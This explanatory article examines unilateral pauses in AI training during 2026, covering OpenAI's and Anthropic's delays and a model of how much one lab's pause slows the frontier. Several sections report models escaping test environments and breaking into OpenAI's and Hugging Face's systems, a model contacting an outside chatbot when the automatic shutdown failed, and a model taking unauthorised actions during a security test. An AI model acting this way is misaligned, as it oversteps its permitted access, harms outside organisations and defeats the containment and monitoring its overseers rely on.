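# What a single AI lab's voluntary slowdown changes, and for how long

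## What is a unilateral pause, and what could it change?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, planned to start training its next model in November 2026 but postponed this until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as the company's own decision, and competitors such as OpenAI and Google remained free to continue training their own models.

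A unilateral pause is a halt, delay or slowdown that one company chooses while its rivals have no duty to follow. The term also applies outside AI. Drug companies have stopped trials of their own medicines, and biotechnology companies have given up crops they had spent years developing. In AI, a few weeks can matter because the leading companies are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's estimate that six weeks is a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These figures deserve some caution, since a company that wants credit for pausing has a reason to stress how much it is giving up.

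Pauses also differ in what ends them. Anthropic gave a minimum length. OpenAI, which paused training more than once in 2026, tied its September restart to its own readiness. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A conditional pause ends if rivals fail to match it within a stated time. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an older idea, that the single leading lab could use its lead for safety work without anyone's agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander labelled the open-ended stop SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in order to argue against it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of SURA under which companies that take the danger seriously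 have a moral duty to stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.

### How companies train and release a frontier model

The frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A company builds such a model in stages. The first, pre-training, is a very large computing job that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text, code and other data well. Later, in reinforcement learning, the company gives the model tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and rewards successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. Each of these jobs is called a training run.

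The stages carry different risks. A model in pre-training only makes predictions, whereas in reinforcement learning it often runs code and uses other software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work, because they can combine a capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. This helps explain why several of the 2026 pauses applied to reinforcement learning in particular.

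Between training runs, the company tests the model's skills and checks for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Staff may use the model well before any customer does. The company then releases it to the public through an app such as ChatGPT, or sells access through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The company can give some customers more access than others.

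A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the OpenAI framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified its model Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The classification required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

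Such a framework can lead to a pause, because work has to wait if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The pause is still the company's own choice, since the company wrote the threshold, takes the measurements and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

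### What a company can pause

Research is the broadest activity a lab could pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving distinguishes between a lab that stops only its frontier training runs and one that also stops small-scale research into new capabilities. He would accept either. Researchers use small experiments to find methods that make the next large run more effective, so a lab that continues them may win back some of the lost weeks when it restarts. Irving considers it an advantage that a company acting alone can define its pause to suit its existing teams, which disrupts its other work less than a common definition would. But this also makes the pause harder for outsiders to check, since only the company knows exactly what it covers.

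Anthropic's delay was narrower still and applied to one training run, the pre-training of its next model. A company can also restrict how it uses its own models internally. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. When early tests of Astra in August could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI tightened security controls on its more capable models and related work.

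A company can hold back a model's release, the stage that the public sees, for everyone or only for some users. OpenAI first delayed Astra, then planned a general release that reserved the model's most advanced hacking capabilities for a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's September pause covered only internal research and development, while ChatGPT and the public API ran as usual, according to the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

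Withholding a model looks much the same to customers as stopping its development, but the difference inside the company is large. The company can keep training the withheld model and its successors, and staff can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. OpenAI already uses coding agents, models that carry out programming work by themselves, internally. Chips that would have answered customers' requests can be used for research, although lost sales also leave less money for buying more of them. A company could therefore hold back a release for months without losing research time, while the gap widened between what it had and what outsiders knew about. The danger inside the company would grow too. OpenAI gave this as a reason for slowing its training in August, saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally rise with their capabilities and that its safeguards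 had to stay ahead.

### Orders, agreements and convenient delays

A pause ordered by a regulator is clearly not unilateral, because the company has no choice. In US drug regulation, an order that stops a trial is called a clinical hold. No comparable order caused the AI pauses of 2026. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. When the company stopped training in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The labs did face pressure, and Condon described lawmakers and technical experts urging them to slow down. A company may well stop early in the hope of avoiding an order later. Whatever its motives, the pause is still unilateral if the company could lawfully have continued.

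A moratorium depends on a commitment shared by a whole field. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes one for AI. Developers or outside testers check new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers learn of the result and pause similar work, researchers analyse the danger, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The mildest of the scheme's four versions is entirely voluntary, so the line between coordinated and unilateral pausing is not perfectly sharp.

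A case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, requires an agreement between competitors, as an analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare points out. A lab that decides on its own to pause has made no such agreement. A formal pact to hold back products carries a much higher legal risk, but one company following another does not amount to a pact. Anthropic halted some of its reinforcement learning soon after OpenAI did, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, and nothing public suggests that the two had agreed on it.

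Delays with an ordinary cause are harder to classify. Chips arrive late, a training run fails, or a product is not ready to sell, and the company later describes the wait as caution. The test is whether the company would have stopped even if it had given no thought to safety. Nobody can observe that directly, so an outsider has to estimate it from the company's earlier plans, what similar companies did at the time, and whether work restarted once the stated reason had gone.

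By Amodei's account, Anthropic's six-week delay passes the test. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend) and the security of its weights. His statement leaves open whether the chips and data for the run were ready in November, which only the company can answer.

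OpenAI's summer delays seem to have been partly forced and partly voluntary. After a break-in that began in its own systems, any company would probably have taken some of them offline, whatever its views on AI risk. But OpenAI also held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, well after smaller-scale training had resumed, while it tightened security and gathered more evidence about how its models behaved. That looks more like a choice. It is even harder to tell how much of the delay to Astra's release was voluntary. OpenAI attributed the delay to the model's hacking ability, but Fortune reported that the release had already slipped by some weeks because of the July stoppage, and Axios noted that its timing had been unclear from the start. Without an earlier release date, the delay is hard to measure.

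A number is often the best answer to the test. If a hardware fault would have delayed a run by two weeks anyway and the company waited six, four of those weeks were voluntary.

### Five outcomes

People who disagree about unilateral pauses frequently have different effects in mind. Five of them need separate measurement:

- Delay to the company itself: how much later its next model arrives than it would have without the pause. This can be less than the length of the pause if other work goes on in the meantime.
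- Delay to the frontier: how much later anyone at all reaches a given level of capability.
- Transfer to rivals: the customers, staff, investment or technical position that pass to competitors because the company paused.
- New safety methods: tools, tests and techniques that exist because of the pause. They count for more if other labs take them up.
- Changed behaviour by others: rivals that slow down, governments that act or foreign states that negotiate because they saw the company stop.

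The case against pausing alone rests mostly on the frontier and on transfer. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 the heads of the leading labs were coming to believe that AI might soon need a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Anthropic had warned in June that a unilateral slowdown could even reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept advancing, according to The Irish Times in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). There is also a financial worry. When OpenAI paused in August and Anthropic did not, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that their release dates might diverge just as both companies were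 preparing to sell shares to the public.

Supporters put more weight on how a pause could affect the behaviour of others. Irving favours a pause that may lead other companies to stop. The lab would move staff to alignment and product work in the meantime, and would resume training if the others did not stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes a related argument for halting AI research and development more generally. Lifland argues that a halt would buy time and show China that the intention was serious, and wants negotiations to follow immediately. Effects on others are the hardest to attribute to a pause. Anthropic halted after OpenAI did, but it had just had incidents of its own and might have stopped anyway.

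A unilateral pause can improve safety without delaying the frontier. Suppose that two labs, A and B, are level, and that A stops work on its next model for six weeks. A's model arrives six weeks late, but B's arrives on schedule with the same abilities, so the frontier is not delayed. If A uses the time to build a better system for monitoring its models, and B later installs it, the pause still makes both labs safer. If B is instead three months behind and continues at its usual speed, the same pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks, because no other lab could have reached it sooner. It also cuts A's lead by nearly half.

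## What happened when OpenAI paused training in 2026?

OpenAI interrupted work on its most capable models several times between July and October 2026. In two training pauses, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and almost all frontier work for eleven days from 20 September. Narrower stops affected particular models and kinds of computing job, and some lasted longer than the pauses that made the news. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout.

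### The July incident

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. The models got out of the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity.

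OpenAI had already interrupted these tests once that month. On 5 July its security team opened an incident after heavy activity by the models knocked out an internal service. The team repaired the service, and the tests were running again by 8 July. The people leading the response did not yet know how far the models had strayed from their tasks, although another team had noticed warning signs in late May. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The first restart came too early because OpenAI had fixed the visible fault without finding its cause.

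OpenAI next halted the riskier uses of frontier models in its research clusters. This pause was wider than the previous one and has no single end date. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some were still waiting for upgrades on 26 August. The company also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed reinforcement learning runs for its frontier models.

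### Astra and the August announcement

A test result then slowed work on one model, Astra, which had played no part in the July break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. The next day it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Work that met them continued, so Astra's development slowed but did not stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed development because of what its own AI could do.

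On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause, which applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. That description did not cover pre-training or research models that OpenAI did not plan to sell. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued. As of 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra jobs to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work was first in the queue.

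Press accounts disagree about when OpenAI's two-week pause began. Condon puts the company's first halt in July, after the break-in became public, whereas Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, puts it in August. OpenAI's announcement, which made the pause public on 18 August, gives no start date, but it describes the two weeks in the past tense, so they must have begun by about 4 August. The company had little reason to stop before the alert of 19 July, so the pause started between then and about 4 August. Condon may have been counting the halt in the research clusters, which did begin in July.

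The July incident probably set off the pause, and the evidence about Astra then gave OpenAI a reason to keep other restrictions in place for longer. OpenAI cited both as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But if the pause began by 4 August, it began before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August because it first wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that its models were aligned. It set no numerical threshold for either condition. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published their own investigation of the July incident two days before the run began, but investigating the incident is different from approving a restart. OpenAI did not publish the run's original start date.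 The wait delayed the run by 39 days if the company was ready to start the day after the July alert, and by less if it was ready later.

OpenAI later released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September, and by 11 September Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described the launch as having already happened. The release therefore came between two and three and a half weeks after OpenAI announced the pause.

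### Eleven days in September

The second training pause was broader than the first, though a smaller incident triggered it. On 20 September, an internal research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run manually.

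OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. In August it had kept smaller training runs and evaluations going, partly to gather the evidence it needed for the larger run. ChatGPT and the API again ran as usual. Before restarting, the company had to validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which people or models attack the new defences to find gaps.

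Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, the date in Condon's report, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The four weeks between the announcements therefore give a misleading picture of the pause's length. KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models had both resumed, with no internet access during frontier training.

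Three days before the restart on 1 October, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a stricter future rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an aspiration, and the restart should be judged against the more modest conditions it had set itself in September. OpenAI also expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

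On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called this a delay, but the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests that the version would never appear. Customers might wait a few weeks for a delayed release, but would have to wait for a successor if OpenAI had scrapped this one. Either way, the decision rested on how the model behaved in tests, so OpenAI would probably have made it even if training had never stopped.

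### What happened to the models, the staff and the chips

OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident. It plans a fresh run with additional alignment improvements, so the delay will be longer than the 11-day pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the run was six weeks old when OpenAI stopped it. Resuming on 1 October would have made the model 11 days late, whereas starting again makes it about seven and a half weeks late, less any time the team saves by knowing what worked before. Because this was a research model, some of that delay may never affect a product. The same is true of the model behind the July break-in, whose weights OpenAI quarantined.

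During the summer pause, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its posts of 18 and 26 August do not give the number of staff moved, so it is hard to say how much this set back other work, but the company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds overhead to every monitored job, even after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. Forlini described this as an extra 20% on aspects of training, which sounds broader than OpenAI's figure, since inference is only part of what a training run uses. By comparison, experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power for investigating the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million,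 a small one-off sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

Pausing a training run does not necessarily leave chips idle. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes "high-compute" tests for the September restart, in which the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment. Customers could also have used some of the spare capacity. Earlier that month, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. A company with that much demand loses less by pausing than one with chips to spare, because it can sell some of the computing power it isn't using for training.

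### What Anthropic slowed

In mid-August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When OpenAI announced its pause a few days later, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.

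About two weeks after that, at the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. If the pause had ended by then, it began in mid-August or earlier. Anthropic may then have been pausing some of its own training while publicly saying that a pause was unnecessary. The two positions are consistent if the risk report dealt mainly with models already in use, but nothing in the public statements indicated that.

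OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks before the other company did, but neither published a start date, so it is unknown which of the overlapping pauses began first. Both companies traced the behaviour behind their incidents partly to their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, as Nolan reported. The transfers started in April, three months before the incidents, so the pause cannot have caused them, though accounts of the summer slowdown sometimes include them. They would have slowed Anthropic's products somewhat even without the pause. Anthropic's later delay to the pre-training of its next model was a separate decision.

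### The calendar from July to December

The calendar below follows the two companies that announced pauses. Some entries are ranges because the companies did not publish an exact date.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | Detects the break-in, halts risky jobs in its research clusters and discloses its role | |
| Late July | | Two incidents become public |
| Between 19 July and 18 August | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Probably pauses training of unreleased models in part of this period |
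| 7 August | Pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls | |
| Mid-August | Announces the two-week pause (18 August) | Argues that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 28 August | Starts its largest reinforcement learning run | |
| Around 1 September | Rates Astra as Critical | Discloses a training pause of several weeks |
| 1–11 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September | Second training pause begins | |
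| 25 September | Announces the second pause | |
| 28 September | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |
| 23 October | Announces that training has resumed | |
| 5 November | Introduces GPT-6 Cyber | |
| 9 November | Introduces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs | |
| November–December | | Holds off pre-training its next model until at least January |

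These dates are good evidence about the order of events. They rule out, for instance, the idea that the summer pause kept OpenAI from launching a major model for long. They also show that little time passed between the pauses, since the largest reinforcement learning run had been going for only 23 days when the September pause began. If OpenAI had been ready to start that run on 20 July, and the September pause stopped it too, the run would have had 23 days of training by 1 October instead of the 73 it would have had without the pauses.

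Release dates are much weaker evidence of how much the pauses delayed OpenAI. The company already had a version of Astra with striking new abilities in early August, so the launch a month later mostly reflected training done before or around the pause. The pauses held up models that were still in training or waiting to start, and any delay to those would appear in later releases. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 5 November, came five weeks after the restart. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that was late, on time or early without the schedule OpenAI had in June.

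The calendar also can't be used to determine whether Google, xAI or the leading Chinese labs gained anything, because it doesn't include their releases. Adding them would be of limited help. A model that one of these labs released in September would have gone through most of its training before OpenAI stopped, so its release date would be weak evidence of how the lab responded. A rival that started a bigger run in response to the August announcement would need months to train, test and release the model. Anthropic is also a poor comparison, because it was slowing its own work in some of the same weeks.

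## How much does one lab's pause delay the most advanced AI?

One lab's pause can delay the frontier by at most the length of the pause, and usually delays it by less, because rivals keep working. The delay depends mainly on how far ahead the lab was and how much its rivals had been learning from it. A simple model combines these factors, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives rough values for its inputs.

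### A simple model

Suppose lab A leads its nearest rival, lab B, by L months, meaning that B would need L months to reach A's present capability. Both labs normally move at the same pace, so months can serve as the unit of progress. A now pauses for P months. The frontier would otherwise have advanced by P months in that time, but now it advances only if B gets past the point where A stopped.

B also slows down a little, because part of its progress comes from what it learns from A, for example by studying A's products, reading its papers or hiring its staff. If this share of B's progress, called the spillover, is s, then B advances (1 − s)P months during a pause of P months. B started L months behind, so it ends the pause (1 − s)P − L months ahead of the point where A stopped, or behind that point if the number is negative.

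If B falls short, the frontier has not moved and the delay is the whole of P. If B gets past, the delay is P − [(1 − s)P − L], which simplifies to L + sP. The delay when the pause ends is the smaller of the two:

delay = min(P, L + sP)

Some of this may not last, because A may restart with better plans or more chips and recover part of the lost ground. If r is the share regained, the rebound, then:

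lasting delay = (1 − r) × min(P, L + sP)

As an illustration, suppose lab A leads lab B by three months, a quarter of B's pace depends on A, and A pauses for six months. B makes 4.5 months of progress during the pause and ends 1.5 months ahead of A. The frontier is then 4.5 months behind where it would have been without the pause. If labs later make up half of that delay, the lasting delay is 2.25 months.

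In this example, B catches up with A after four months, or L/(1 − s). Until then, each extra week of pausing delays the frontier by a week. After that, an extra week delays the frontier by less than two days, though it still puts A a full week further behind its own schedule.

A lab with no lead starts in that position. With the same spillover, an 11-day pause by a lab level with its rival delays the frontier by about three days. If the pausing lab is behind, another lab sets the frontier, and the delay is only the spillover term sP, where s is the share of the leader's pace that depends on the paused lab. That share is probably small. If it is 10%, a six-month pause by a trailing lab would delay the frontier by 18 days.

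### How large are the leads?

Among the top US companies, leads are short and the leader changes often. In mid-April 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 157.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Each score's margin of error was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year from September 2024. At that rate, all four companies were within about ten weeks of one another.

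By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Two months later, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave the two companies the same model score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly ahead by then, at 179.4 against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That comparison favours Anthropic, which tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public settings. Three points would be a lead of about eleven weeks at 14 points a year, or five to six weeks if the frontier now moves twice as fast.

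These scores are all for released models, but the frontier includes unreleased ones. In November Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3, almost seven points above its best released model. That gap was more than twice the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, but its score on this index is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company was ahead at the end of 2026, or by how many weeks.

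How much a short pause delays the most advanced AI depends heavily on how far ahead the pausing lab is. During OpenAI's 11-day stop in September, a rival with a spillover of a quarter would have advanced a little over eight days. If OpenAI led by more than that, the frontier lost the full 11 days. If the two were level, it lost about three, and if OpenAI was behind, perhaps one. Anthropic had an internal model in September that scored 181.8, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in November. OpenAI may well have been second when it stopped, so the lower figures look more likely.

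The lag of Chinese and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is longer. Estimates of it vary with the method:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
- For open-weight models, Epoch AI's average was four months between January and May 2026, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure counts a model as having caught up unless the older one is significantly better. On a stricter test, which requires a higher score, the lag is six months.
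- On hacking skills alone, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test data is public but eight to ten months where it is private.

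The last result suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far the followers are behind, since those labs may tune their models to public tests. A gap of six to nine months in general ability seems a fair estimate.

That lag hardly matters when a single US lab stops, because another US lab is much closer. If all the US labs stopped together, that lag would become L. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. The model's results support this argument. With a seven-month lead and a spillover of a quarter, a three-year pause by every US lab would delay the frontier by 16 months, and China would hold the lead for more than half of the pause.

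### How fast do rivals learn from the leader?

Nobody has measured s directly, but the labs clearly believe it is above zero. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

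In one well-documented case, a rival needed about four months to reproduce a new approach after seeing that it worked. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind the best proprietary models at launch.

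The computing power used in training also suggests that followers get help. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5 an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, eleven times as many. General improvements in training methods explain only part of this gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year. Over the five and a half months between the two releases, that is a reduction by a factor of a little over two. The rest could come from distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It could also come from tuning to benchmarks, a more efficient design or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which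 Epoch AI labels speculative.

The steady lag of open-weight models is also weak evidence that followers' progress depends on the leaders. Followers with much less computing power than the leaders have stayed three to six months behind for years, as one would expect if they were learning from the leaders. But they also buy similar chips and read the same public research, which would keep the lag fairly steady even if they learned nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

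Spillover also takes time. If a technique takes four months to spread, a rival in the first weeks of a pause is still absorbing work the leader did four months earlier. ChatGPT stayed available in September, so anyone studying or copying it lost nothing. For a pause of days or weeks, s is therefore probably close to zero, which would make the three-day figure for a level lab too high. A value of one quarter is easier to defend for a pause of a year or more, and s could be higher for a follower that relies on distillation.

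Holding back a release, by contrast, immediately prevents rivals from distilling or studying the new model. This may not delay the most advanced AI at all, but it slows rivals and widens the lab's lead.

### How much comes back after the pause?

How much of the delay a lab can recover depends on which work continued during the pause. While Anthropic's pre-training run was on hold, the methods for it could keep improving. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it rises by about 23% in six weeks. A run that starts in January with the better methods should therefore produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November. But the lab still loses the chance to train the November model and use it to help develop the next one.

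In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a related problem with proposals to cap pre-training. As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, labs held at such a cap could spend the time finding better ways to train models, and would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, and most of that difference came after pre-training. A lab that delays only its pre-training can therefore still make its models much more capable by other means.

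Computing time, however, can't be saved for later. A chip that stands idle for 11 days doesn't run faster afterwards. If the research clusters were already full before the pause, the lab can't run the backlog of experiments on top of its normal work after the restart, so its later experiments are delayed too. It can drop the least promising ones, and so lose a smaller share of its results than of its experiments. It can also give the restarted run more chips. In principle, 23% more computing power would make up for six weeks of missed efficiency gains, but those chips would have to come from other work.

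Researchers disagree about how much a lab can learn without large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes between innovations that need many operations, such as training a large model, and innovations that need few operations but a lot of hardware at once, such as better ways of splitting a job between chips. A lab that stopped large training runs would have to halt much of the first kind of work but could continue the second.

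Evidence suggests that the largest gains in algorithmic efficiency appear only at scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested in small experiments explained less than a factor of ten, and others in the wider literature explained less than another factor of ten. Much of the remainder seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the clearest case, the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Switching to it from the older design was equivalent to having about six times the computing power in runs of 10^15 operations, 28 times in runs of 10^17 and, by extrapolation, about 91 times at the scale used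 when it was introduced in 2017. A lab restricted to small experiments might have thought it a useful but modest improvement. This suggests that a pause covering all large runs has a smaller rebound than one that delays a single run.

Anthropic's internal scores are the closest thing to a direct observation of a pause's effect. Its best internal model scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, despite the company's summer training pause. The six-point rise from August to September could be a rebound, or it could equally have come from training runs that the pause didn't affect. Three scores aren't enough to tell which, but by autumn the pause of several weeks had not obviously lowered them.

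For a delay like Anthropic's, a rebound of half is a reasonable guess, and possibly a low one. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would make the rebound smaller by slowing the research it depends on.

The table applies the model to several cases. All inputs are illustrative, and the last column assumes that half of the delay comes back.

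| Case | Lead (L) | Spillover (s) | Pause (P) | Delay when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops for six months | 3 months | 0.25 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 2.25 months |
| OpenAI in September, level with its rival | 0 | 0.25 | 11 days | 3 days | 1–2 days |
| OpenAI in September, one month ahead | 30 days | 0.25 | 11 days | 11 days | 5–6 days |
| Anthropic's delay, level with its rival | 0 | 0.25 | 42 days | 10–11 days | 5 days |
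| Anthropic's delay, one month ahead | 30 days | 0.25 | 42 days | 40–41 days | 20 days |
| Trailing lab stops for six months | None | 0.1 | 6 months | 18 days | 9 days |

The rows for Anthropic are calculated as if all its frontier work had stopped during the delay. Only one run was delayed, so these figures are upper limits for the given lead and spillover.

### The overhang argument

Some critics of pausing argue that a delay can make things worse. While training is on hold, chips, data and better methods accumulate. When the pause ends, someone uses all of them at once, and the delayed progress arrives in a jump. Suppose every lab stopped large runs for a year but continued research at the usual rate. Better methods would make the first run after the pause equivalent to one with six times the computing power of the last run before it, or twelve times if the labs had also doubled their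 chips. Society would go from the old models to the new ones without the intermediate versions in which people could find problems while they were still small.

This is a serious argument against a long pause that covers only large training runs. It is weaker if the pause also covers research, because fewer new methods then accumulate, and weaker still if the gains from new methods appear only at scale, because the lab cannot fully develop those methods while it waits. A long pause would probably also slow chip purchases, which companies fund partly with the revenue and investment that new models bring in.

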